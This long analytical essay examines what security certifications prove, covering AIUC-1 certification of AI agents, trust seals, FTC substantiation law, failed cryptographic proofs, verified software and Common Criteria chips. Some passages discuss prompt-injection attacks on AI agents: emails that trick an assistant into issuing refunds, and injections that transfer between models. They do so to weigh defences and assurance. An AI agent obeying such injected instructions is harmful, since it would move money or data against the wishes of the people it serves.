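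Companies that sell testing describe the law in stronger terms. Synack, a security-testing company, writes in *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline* that organisations must "demonstrate that their systems withstand real-world attack conditions". Synack is right that written policies alone won't satisfy Article 15. But nobody can demonstrate that a system withstands every real attack, and the draft standard doesn't require it.

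### What certified companies advertise

UiPath announced in March 2026 that its certification ["validates that UiPath's AI agents operate safely and securely in real-world business environments"]. 

The sentence comes from UiPath's press release and goes well beyond what the audit can support. Tests can show that the agents handled certain scenarios on a given date, and an audit can show that controls were in place, but neither shows how the agents will behave in every business that uses them.

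Other announcements make similar leaps. Fieldguide, which sells software to accountants, says AIUC-1 provides independent verification that agents meet rigorous standards for "attack resistance", among other things. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, added the certificate to its public registry so that buyers could find providers that "have demonstrated safe, secure, and reliable AI agents". BSI, which performs some of the audits, is slightly more careful and calls certified agents "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for business use.

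Many holders also announce that they are the first of their kind to earn the certificate. ElevenLabs was the first voice-AI company, UiPath the first enterprise automation platform and KPMG the first of the Big Four accounting firms. In November the accounting-software company BlackLine called itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" to do so (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The certificate evidently has some value in sales, which gives companies a reason to get it as cheaply as they can.

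Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has published a plainer statement. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks such policies, Cursor updated its security policy in August to state that it holds AIUC-1 and two ISO/IEC certificates, and that customers can request the certificates and reports. Buyers still have to find out what the certificate covers.

### Who chooses, who tests and who pays

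The security executive Lenny Zeltser considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that somebody tested the controls, but he doubts some of the incentives behind it. He explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the scheme doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to submit. A company could certify a harmless agent that answers questions and sell a riskier one that issues refunds. He advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. AIUC's own proposals to the Financial Stability Board would include this information in the assurance record.

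The vendor also chooses its auditor, and audit firms that want repeat business have a reason to be lenient. Leniency would mostly affect the review of policies and other documents, because AIUC runs the technical tests whichever auditor the vendor picks.

Zeltser is more concerned that AIUC itself writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares this with credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. By Sigman's account, AIUC also helps companies fix their weaknesses and then tests the result, which is another conflict. Under the international rules for certifying management systems, an accredited certifier may not advise a client on the system it certifies. Vendors, including UiPath and ElevenLabs,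 also helped write the standard.

AIUC's founders reply that they would bear losses on agents they had wrongly certified. The rating agencies, by contrast, didn't have to pay when a bond they had rated highly failed. AIUC's approach has a good precedent in UL, the organisation that grades safes, which insurers financed in its early years because they paid for the fires that faulty products caused. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, argues that an insurer who has to price jailbreaks and data leaks will discipline companies faster than any framework document.

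An insurer can profit even if its customers aren't secure, though, as long as it charges enough. Suppose it covers 1,000 agents, each with a 2% chance of causing a £100,000 loss in a year. About 20 customers a year will suffer a successful attack and claims will average £2 million, but a premium of £3,000 per agent brings in £3 million. The insurer can lose money if it underestimates the risk, particularly if one attack works on many customers at once, but it can protect itself with exclusions and payment limits. Neely suggests asking vendors what their insurer excluded.

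The reply also depends on who pays the claims. If AIUC only arranged policies that another insurer carried, it would lose future business after a bad year, but that insurer would bear most of the immediate loss. Insurance also leaves some harm uncovered. When an agent leaks a customer's private messages, the insurance may pay the company's legal bills without making up for the customer's loss.

Outside bodies have started to back the scheme. In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC announced a joint assurance offering (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's established report on a company's data-security controls, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The AICPA has its own reputation to protect, though its members also earn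 fees from the audits.

### Lessons from website trust seals

Website privacy seals show what can happen when incentives are bad. In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. The economist Benjamin Edelman tested whether the seal identified trustworthy sites in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009). He compared lists of certified sites with SiteAdvisor's ratings of about half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor automatically downloaded programs from websites and signed up with new email addresses to see how much spam arrived.

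SiteAdvisor rated 2.5% of the sites it tested as untrustworthy, but 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal. A visitor who relied on the seal would therefore have done worse than one who picked a site at random. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. A rival seal, BBBOnLine, had somewhat stricter requirements, and its holders were slightly more trustworthy than average.

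Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. A seal that is easy to get is most useful to sites that visitors would otherwise distrust, so those sites have the strongest reason to apply. The study doesn't show that the seal made anyone behave worse, and a site can send spam while following its stated privacy policy. Still, visitors took the seal to mean that a site was trustworthy, which TRUSTe had hardly checked.

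AIUC-1 involves far more checking than those seals did, since AIUC attacks the agent itself. But adverse selection depends on how much harder it is for a weak agent to pass, and an outsider can't judge this without a pass mark. ElevenLabs advertises that companies building on its platform start with up to 75% of the requirements met. One of them, the Italian property site Immobiliare.it, got its certificate in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time configuring the tests. This may be because of the work ElevenLabs had already done, or because the test requires little of applicants. A researcher could repeat Edelman's method by attacking certified and uncertified agents in the same way and comparing the results.

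### The law on security claims

Companies that exaggerate what a certificate covers may also break the law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive advertising. Under its 1984 policy statement on substantiation, a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. A company that claims a certain level of proof in an ad, for example with the words "tests show", must have at least that much. If the ad doesn't mention a level of proof, the FTC decides what counts as a reasonable basis by considering factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting evidence and how much evidence experts would expect.

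A vendor can support the claim "We hold an AIUC-1 certificate" with little more than the certificate, but to claim "Our agents operate securely" it needs evidence about security in the conditions where customers use the agents. The FTC's 2025 case against Workado shows that a narrow test can fail to support a broad claim. Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the company had built it for academic writing, and independent tests on general text found an accuracy of 53%. A vendor whose agent resisted a fixed set of injections would have a similar problem if it claimed resistance to injections in general.

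The FTC judges an advertisement by how a reasonable member of its audience would understand it. Vendors of agents could argue that their buyers are security officers, who know that no audit guarantees security. That argument is weaker for a badge on a public website, because small businesses without a security officer will also see it.

Certifiers are also liable for their promises to recheck what they certify. In 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it told the public it did for every certified company. The FTC had brought a similar case in 2010 against ControlScan, whose seals displayed the current date although it reviewed sites weekly at most. AIUC makes the same kind of promise with its quarterly retests, and a regulator can check the test records to see whether AIUC kept it.

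European law has separate rules for advertising to consumers and to businesses. Under the directive on unfair commercial practices, which protects consumers, an advertisement can be misleading even if every fact in it is correct, when the overall presentation deceives. A separate directive from 2006 covers misleading advertising to businesses, which buy most agents. It requires member states to empower courts or authorities to demand evidence for an advertiser's factual claims. A vendor that advertises "attack resistance" could have to produce its test results, including the attacks that succeeded.

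## Have security proofs held up in cryptography?

Since the 1980s, cryptographers have published proofs that cover every attacker within a resource limit, including attackers whose methods nobody has thought of. Cryptography should therefore be the field most likely to support a certificate against open-ended attacks, and its record is long enough to show how such claims fail.

### A security game and a reduction

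Suppose Alice and Bob share a short secret key k, and Alice wants to send Bob one message m. She feeds the key to a generator G, a public program that stretches it into a long string of random-looking bits, and combines that string with the message:

c = m ⊕ G(k)

The symbol ⊕ means flipping the bits of m where the string has a 1. Bob has the key, so he can flip the same bits back.

Cryptographers define security for this scheme with a game:

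1. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
2. A referee picks a random key, tosses a coin to choose one of the messages, and gives the attacker its encryption.
3. The attacker guesses which message it was.

A blind guess wins half the time. The scheme is secure if no attacker within the time limit does noticeably better.

Now suppose somebody had a program A that won 60% of these games. Anyone could use A to test whether a string r came from the generator or from real coin tosses. The tester plays the referee, but encrypts with r in place of G(k). If r came from coin tosses, the encrypted message is random too, so A learns nothing and wins 50% of the time. If r came from the generator, A is playing the real game and wins 60%. In general,

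Pr[A wins the real game] − ½ = Pr[A wins | r from G] − Pr[A wins | r random]

This argument, called a reduction, converts any attack on the scheme into a test that recognises the generator's output and takes about as long to run as the attack. If no such test exists, then no such attack exists either. The argument doesn't depend on how the attack works, so it also covers attacks nobody has invented.

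But the result is conditional, because nobody has proved that any generator can pass every fast test. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

The theorem also covers only the game, where the attacker sees one encryption and can't change it, so it doesn't rule out two other attacks. If Alice uses the same key for a second message, anyone who sees both encrypted messages can XOR them so that the generator's output cancels, leaving m₁ ⊕ m₂, which often reveals most of both messages. An attacker who knows where a payment amount sits in the message can also change it by flipping bits in the encrypted message, without learning the key.

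### OCB2, where the proof was wrong

Modern schemes therefore also have to detect tampering. Phillip Rogaway published one of them, OCB2, in 2004 with a security proof, and ISO made it an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found that an attacker who had seen the encryption of just one message of his choice could forge a ciphertext that the receiver would accept. Tetsu Iwata and Bertram Poettering soon extended the attack to read encrypted messages. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (2019), by all four researchers, describes the results.

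The mistake was in how one theorem relied on another. OCB2 uses a component that comes in two variants, and the component's theorem holds only if nobody uses both variants with the same setting. Rogaway's proof for OCB2 relied on that theorem, but some forged messages make the receiver use both variants with the same setting. The underlying cipher was sound, and two related schemes, OCB1 and OCB3, were unaffected. The error had gone unnoticed for 14 years, and OCB2 had been in an ISO standard for nine of them.

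A scheme can be secure even if its proof is wrong. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof for OAEP, a widely used way of preparing messages for RSA encryption. The same year, other cryptographers used a different argument to prove that OAEP is secure when used with RSA.

A proof checker such as Lean makes an error like the one in OCB2 much less likely, because it rejects a proof that uses a theorem without establishing its conditions. People still have to state the theorem correctly. The cryptographer Matthew Green warns in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that such proofs are "highly sensitive to how you've formulated the theorem statement", which often takes a human expert to check.

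### KRACK, where the proofs left something out

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. Changhua He and colleagues proved in 2005 that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms who is taking part. Jakob Jonsson had proved in 2002 that WPA2's usual encryption method is secure, provided no packet number repeats under the same key.

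Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the combination in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017). If the third message of the handshake arrives again, a phone that follows the standard reinstalls the key it is already using and restarts its packet numbering. An attacker can cause this by interfering with the exchange. The phone then encrypts new packets with bit strings it has already used, the same mistake as Alice using her key twice.

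Both theorems remained true, because the attacker never learned the key and Jonsson's proof had assumed that packet numbers don't repeat. But the proofs of the handshake didn't model when a device installs the key, so nobody had shown that the handshake satisfied that assumption. Windows and iOS escaped the main attack because they violated the standard by ignoring the repeated message, so an assessor who checked only conformity would have marked them down.

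The retry loop around CaMeL's interpreter had a similar flaw, since it was outside the part that tracked secrets.

### SIKE, where the hard problem was easy

SIKE was a method for agreeing on secret keys, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Its security relied on the difficulty of finding a secret map, called an isogeny, between two elliptic curves. To make the method work, each side also published where its secret map sent certain points.

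In July 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) moved SIKE into the fourth round of its search for new standards. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*. They used the extra points and a theorem from 1997 to recover the secret key for SIKE's smallest parameters in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST had expected those parameters to be about as hard to break as AES-128, a standard cipher whose keys nobody can find by trying every possibility.

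The reduction was sound, but it showed only that breaking SIKE would solve a certain problem, and that problem turned out to be easy. Researchers had studied the construction for 11 years by then. Small changes were enough to restore the security of OCB2 and WPA2, but SIKE could not be repaired.

### The dispute over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had criticised this style of argument in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first circulated in 2004. They preferred the term "reductionist security argument", because "proof" suggests a certainty that such arguments can't give. They pointed to proofs like OAEP's, whose gap went unnoticed for years, and to security definitions that don't match what attackers do.

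They also criticised loose reductions, in which a fast attack yields only a slow solution to the hard problem. For example, a well-known proof for RSA signatures loses a factor equal to the number of messages signed. Suppose breaking the RSA key takes 2¹¹² steps, and the attacker sees signatures on 2³⁰ messages. The proof then guarantees only that forging takes about 2¹¹² / 2³⁰ = 2⁸² steps. Forging may be as hard as breaking the key, but the proof doesn't establish this. A certificate that cited the theorem and a standard key length would therefore claim more security than the proof supports.

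Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that having to defend the relevance of proofs felt "ridiculous", and accused the two of misunderstanding the research. Mihir Bellare had given a more practical defence in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* (1998). He conceded that nobody proves a scheme secure outright, but argued that a reduction saves work because, if every attack on a protocol yields an attack on its underlying primitive, cryptographers can concentrate on the primitive. A thousand products may rely on one primitive, so a failed attack on it is evidence for the security of all of them.

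The breaks of OCB2 and SIKE and the KRACK attack on WPA2 support both critics and defenders of security proofs. Proofs didn't prevent these failures, as Koblitz and Menezes would expect. But a careful reader of each theorem could have looked in the place where it failed, which was the argument for OCB2, the definition for KRACK and the assumption for SIKE. A test report on a language model narrows the search for flaws much less.

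### AI and the hard problems in 2026

RSA relies on the difficulty of finding two large primes from their product. RSA Laboratories published a list of such products as public targets, and for six years the largest anyone had factored had 829 bits. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu announced on 3 September 2026 that he had factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. Weis found the factors of an 896-bit number with Claude on 19 September and published them in *RSA-896* (2026). Anyone can check them by multiplying them together. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that AI coding agents adapted existing factoring software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines.

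These records didn't depend on a new way of factoring, so they are better evidence of how much computing work an attack takes than of whether the hardness assumption holds. The usual formula for the best known method, the number field sieve, gives a rough estimate that an 896-bit number would take about 7 times as much work to factor as an 829-bit one. Compared with the 896-bit number, a 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times the work, which an organisation with a large data centre could manage, and a 2,048-bit key about 35 billion times. In November, Google DeepMind's agents found cheaper ways to attack 1,024-bit keys, though Kovacs (2026) says in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

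AI has also weakened assumptions in theory without making an attack practical. In October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture about how slowly any program must solve certain logic puzzles. Researchers had based many hardness results on it. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

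On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on problems related to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the standards that NIST chose to resist quantum computers. Both rely on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers called CIRG, explains that the number of operations the attack needs grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected as one size parameter, n, increases. But the two standards fix n at 256, and at that size the attack needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. For comparison, the observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards themselves easier to break.

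### The joint statement of 5 December

A separate finding concerns cryptography already in use. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for older algorithms to be replaced faster, citing private disclosures from AI companies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other government offices said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 5 December that leaves out much of what an assessor would need.

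| Question | What the companies disclosed |
|---|---|
| Which algorithms are affected? | "Some of the cryptography that protects the internet", but not NIST's post-quantum standards. They named no algorithm. |
| Where is the weakness? | In the underlying mathematics, so it has always existed. |
| How serious is it? | Not "an immediate threat to the public". They gave no cost for an attack. |
| Who found it, and how? | Researchers at each company, separately, while testing unreleased models. They withheld their methods and the exact dates. |
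| Did both find the same weakness? | They didn't say. |
| Is it related to the lattice attack? | No. |

A day later, the algorithms were still unnamed. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, adds that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the findings break the affected standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the discovery doesn't break RSA with 2,048-bit keys.

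People have also looked for clues about which algorithm is weak in Google's announcement that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop accepting certification authorities' keys that use ECDSA P-256, an elliptic-curve method. Google gave no reason, as Johnson (2026) notes in *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration*, and the timing doesn't establish that P-256 is the weak algorithm.

A certificate stating that a product uses approved cryptography may therefore be true even if it rests on an assumption that two companies know is weaker than the assessor believes. The assessor can't withdraw only the affected certificates without knowing which algorithm is affected. The companies have a good reason for secrecy, since publishing the methods would help attackers before defenders had switched. But years without a published attack are weaker evidence of security when some people who find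 attacks don't publish them.

### Which habits could carry over to prompt injection

Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret, so outsiders can look for weaknesses. They also want designers to explain any fixed numbers in a standard. NIST learned why after it standardised Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator with unexplained constants, in 2006. The next year, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a way to predict the output, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. A supplier of an email assistant could be as open by publishing its system prompt, filters and refund rules, and letting anyone attack a copy with play money. The test would need a winning condition that outsiders can check as easily as Weis's factors, such as a refund with no matching entry in the approvals register.

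Long public scrutiny is harder to copy. NIST held six open conferences on post-quantum standards between 2018 and 2025, according to its *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017). Dustin Moody, who leads the work, told Johnson that every round of evaluation so far has removed at least one candidate because of newly found flaws. AI now speeds up this scrutiny. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme still under evaluation, in about 60 hours. But evidence from failed attacks accumulates only while the target stays the same. RSA's mathematics hasn't changed since 1977, while a supplier may replace its language model several times a year. An ordinary program that checks refunds can stay fixed for much longer, so years of failed attacks on it would be stronger evidence.

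Of the practices in cryptography, safety margins are the hardest to apply to prompt injection. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and Claude's other attack in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) improved on earlier attacks against a seven-round version. Cryptographers can therefore see how many rounds remain beyond the known attacks. With RSA, they can choose a longer key and estimate how much more work an attack would take. Nobody knows of a comparable setting that makes a language model harder to persuade by a predictable amount. An assessor can require an assistant to withstand ten times the expected attack budget, but has no formula for predicting what happens at a hundred times. A cap on the refunds an assistant can issue does provide a margin, but it limits the loss rather than making the attack harder.

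Cryptographers also plan for failure. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) sets out NIST's timetable. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). Less than six weeks after the timetable came out, NIST told Johnson that it was preparing a faster one. New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). Officials made these plans because of quantum computers, but the plans also meant that replacements were ready when AI found an unrelated weakness.

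A certificate for an agent could similarly require the supplier to show that it can replace a model or withdraw a tool within a day. But it is difficult to find a replacement model that doesn't share the original's weakness. NIST's new standards use different mathematics from RSA, whereas prompt-injection emails tuned against one language model often work on another.

CIRG recommends combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, and a proof can show why this helps. If Alice encrypts with two generators and independent keys, c = m ⊕ G₁(k₁) ⊕ G₂(k₂), the scheme is secure in the original game as long as either generator is good, because an attacker who can predict one must still break the other. No such theorem exists for combining two injection detectors.

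No known hard problem underlies a model's resistance to persuasion, but a supplier can reduce the security of a narrower claim to a hard problem. Suppose the department head digitally signs the amount, account and unique payment number of each refund she approves, and an ordinary program pays only after checking that the signature is valid and the number is new. An attacker who obtains a refund the department head never signed must have forged a signature, stolen her key or found a fault in the program. Forging a signature would require breaking a scheme that cryptographers have attacked for years, and the email's wording makes no difference to the check. But the proof offers no protection if a misleading summary persuades her to sign, because the signature is then genuine.

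## Have verified software and certified devices held up?

A program that checks signatures on refunds protects the money only if the program itself has no exploitable fault. Programmers can also prove that it has none. People have used proved software and certified chips long enough to see where such assurances fail.

### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel has full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can undo every protection built on top. On 29 July 2009, the developers of seL4, a small kernel, completed a machine-checked proof that its C code does what its specification prescribes and nothing else. The proof covers about 10,000 lines of code, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*. For some processors, further proofs show that the machine code matches the C code. Other proofs show that one application can't change another's data, block its access to resources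 or learn its secrets without permission.

The Foundation reports no functional error in the proved code since 2009. It has an interest in saying so, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014, so an outsider who found an error could publish it. seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what users still have to trust:

- about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors
- about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel
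- the hardware, including its caches
- devices that write to memory directly, which must not overwrite the kernel
- the conditions for the kernel's own use of virtual memory, which people worked out by hand
- for confidentiality, that nobody learns secrets from timing, which the proof doesn't cover

Every class of unproved code in the kernel has had defects. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical one, in which a cache operation could crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm processors, even in verified configurations. In every earlier version, the kernel didn't check whether the memory involved was still mapped. The proof couldn't reveal the flaw because it assumed that cache operations work. The theorem was still true, and its list of assumptions included the one that failed, but a buyer who took "verified kernel" to mean a kernel that can't crash would have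 been wrong.

The same release fixed a flaw that let a malicious virtual machine, helped by the program managing it, run its own code inside the kernel. That flaw affected only unverified configurations. Verified and unverified configurations are both called seL4, so a certificate would have to state which configuration it covers.

### The CompCert compiler

A compiler can introduce faults into a correct program when translating it for the processor. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that this doesn't happen. If it compiles a program successfully, and the program does nothing that the C language leaves undefined, the assembly code behaves as the C code prescribes.

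In 2011 Csmith's developers published findings from three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and looked for differences in the results. They reported 325 bugs to the teams behind eleven compilers, including CompCert. Six of CompCert's errors were in its front end, which had not been proved correct. One made CompCert wrongly compare −1 with a small positive number as if neither could be negative.

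Two more errors came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which left out the 16-bit limit on a number in one instruction. The theorem was true only of the processor as described, so the proved part of the compiler could produce an instruction that doesn't exist on the real one, and the assembler rejected it.

CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. Csmith's developers spent about six processor-years looking for programs that CompCert translated wrongly, and by early 2011 they could find none for the version under development. Every other compiler they tested translated some programs wrongly. They found errors in the middle stages of translation in all of those compilers, but never in CompCert.

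### Three verified distributed systems

Many online services keep copies of their data on several servers, which have to agree even when messages arrive late or twice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs that they handle this correctly. The researchers looked for errors in the proved protocols for more than eight months and found none, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere.

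Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. For example, one system crashed when a single read returned only part of a client's request, because its code was written to receive the whole request at once. Another bug let a client hide an extra command inside a request, much as in SQL injection. The proof covered what the servers do with a command but not how the surrounding code separates commands.

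Two bugs were in specifications. One specification didn't require each request to take effect exactly once, so a system could satisfy it and still carry out a duplicated request twice. The other three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could make a tool accept an incorrect program. A bug that does this can make the claim "we proved this program" false, whereas the shim-layer bugs only limit what the claim covers.

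| Software | Errors in the specification | Errors in unproved code and tools | Errors in proved code |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, since 2009 | No count published | Some in every class | None reported |
| CompCert, wrong translations found by 2011 | 2 | 6 | None |
| Three distributed systems, 2017 | 2 | 14 | None |

The three distributed systems were research prototypes, and they are too few to estimate how often such bugs occur. But the interface code and specifications where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long, which an assessor can read and test.

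### Proofs that nobody ran

The table assumes that somebody checked the proofs. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* described a case where they hadn't been checked. The code was libcrux, a cryptographic library that implements the post-quantum standard ML-KEM. Its developer, Cryspen, had just written in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that its large verified components had remained free of bugs.

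One step of ML-KEM expands a compressed number y of d bits by rounding. The standard defines it as

⌊(3329·y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

Libcrux's specification used the constant 1664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. For d = 1 and y = 0, the result should be 0, but the specification gave 1664 / 2 = 832. The library's running code used the correct formula, so checking the proof that the code matched the specification would have exposed the mistake. But the build system accepted the proof without checking it. It also didn't check a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into one bit.

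Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed these parts as verified for correctness. That claim was false, and a buyer could not have discovered this by reading the documentation carefully. Symbolic Software wrote about it angrily during a public dispute with Cryspen, but anyone can check the build files. An assessor can avoid this problem by running every proof from scratch and listing each statement that the checker accepts without proof.

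*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped verification in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unproved code. One of them caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

### What memory-safe languages rule out

It takes less work to rule out one class of error throughout a program. In C, for example, a program can write past the end of an array into memory that holds something else, which is called a buffer overflow. Many different inputs can cause one, and an attacker who controls the extra data may be able to take over the program.

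Rust, a memory-safe language, checks each array access while the program runs and stops the program if the access is out of bounds. Its compiler also rejects programs that might use memory after releasing it. As with parameterised queries, the protection doesn't depend on recognising hostile input. Programmers can switch off some of these checks in sections marked "unsafe", so an assessor has to examine those sections and any C code the program calls.

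The libraries that Symbolic Software examined are written in Rust, a memory-safe language, but they still had security flaws. In hpke-rs, a counter that should give every encrypted message a new number returned to zero after about four billion messages. The library then reused old numbers under the same key, the mistake that KRACK caused in Wi-Fi. In another library, a single malformed message could crash the program. A third flaw, a missing check on public keys, let an attacker force the shared secret to zero. None of these flaws involves writing outside an array, so memory safety didn't prevent them.

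### ROCA

Certified chips store secret keys in identity cards and login tokens. In 2017 researchers published ROCA, a flaw in the library that many Infineon chips used to generate RSA keys. The library's fast method of finding primes gave them a recognisable structure, which let an attacker calculate the private key from the public key alone. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* puts the work for a 2,048-bit key at about 50 processor-years, or a month on 600 processors.

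SecurityWeek reported that the flaw affected millions of products. *ROCA*, a page by CRoCS, the research group that found the flaw, says that devices certified at Common Criteria level EAL5+ had contained it since at least 2012. Evaluation assurance levels (EALs) run from 1 to 7, and a plus sign means the product also met some requirements from higher levels.

Patel (2026), a former Common Criteria evaluator, explains in *SoK* that a certificate claims only that a laboratory examined one version of a product, in one configuration, against its security target. The ROCA flaw didn't make that claim false. But some of the certificates named the RSA library as part of the product, so a buyer could reasonably expect it to generate strong keys. The evaluators had approved a key generator that produced weak ones.

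The certificates also did little to help governments find the affected cards. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a warning sent to all EU member states in June 2017 that named two vulnerable products. Estonia's government learned only in September that its identity cards had the flaw, shortly before an election in which citizens could use them to vote online. Certificates often refer to the certificates of their components. Janovsky and colleagues followed these references from the two named products and reached more than a hundred others, but not Estonia's card, which used a different certified chip with the same library.

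### EUCLEAK

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed how to copy a YubiKey 5, a widely used login token with an Infineon chip. The token proves its identity by signing messages, and each signature uses a new secret random number. The time taken by one calculation varied slightly with the value of that number. Roche could recover the number, and with it the private key, by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions. He had worked out the method on a more open product with a similar chip.

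GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024) lists as vulnerable YubiKey 5 tokens with firmware older than 5.7.0 and YubiHSM 2 devices older than 2.4.0. Other Infineon chips, including newer ones, have the same flaw. To exploit it, an attacker needs physical possession of the token and expensive equipment. Roche notes in a talk that Infineon had advertised the YubiKey's chip family as suitable for certification up to EAL6+.

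NinjaLab, Roche's company, says the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest level. If each evaluation had an independent 5% chance of finding it, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%. The evaluators therefore probably shared a blind spot, or looked at the library less closely once others had approved it. Eighty certificates for products with the same library are much weaker evidence than they appear to be.

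Evaluations at this level are meant to establish that a product resists attackers with high attack potential, so whether EUCLEAK disproved that verdict depends on how many points the attack scores. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office, needed recertification because they met the criteria only with updated software. The verdict was therefore wrong for the old versions of those products, and buyers who relied on it had not misread it.

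### Common Criteria certificates and later vulnerabilities

ROCA and EUCLEAK are famous because they were unusually serious, so they don't show how certified products usually fare. Janovsky and colleagues checked 5,356 Common Criteria certificates against the US National Vulnerability Database and found at least one known vulnerability for 362 products, or about 7%. That figure understates the problem, because they could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database, and more than half of those had a vulnerability. The researchers left smart cards out of most of the analysis because that industry seldom reports flaws to the database.

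Of the matched vulnerabilities, 59% became public after certification and 41% were already public. The matching ignored the last part of a version number, so the 41% may include flaws that the supplier had fixed before the evaluation.

The products' assurance levels were almost unrelated to how many vulnerabilities they had, with a correlation of −0.02, where −1 would mean that a higher level always went with fewer flaws. Products with higher levels did tend to have somewhat less severe flaws. The correlation with average severity was −0.28 for the overall assurance level and −0.34 for the level of vulnerability testing alone. Stricter evaluation may therefore prevent some of the worst flaws, but the study can't establish this, because products certified at high levels also differ from the rest in other ways.

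Buffer overflows were the most common weakness, accounting for 892 of 3,114 vulnerabilities. A certificate at any level doesn't guarantee that the evaluators found every overflow, but a memory-safe language would have prevented most of them from giving an attacker control.

In several official updates to certified products, suppliers also argued that a vulnerability was outside the evaluated part of the product, and kept their reasons confidential. Patel says a product can be certified even if nobody examined its most-used features. In such cases the certificate is accurate, but buyers think it covers more than it does because the supplier defined its scope narrowly.

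### AI systems as auditors

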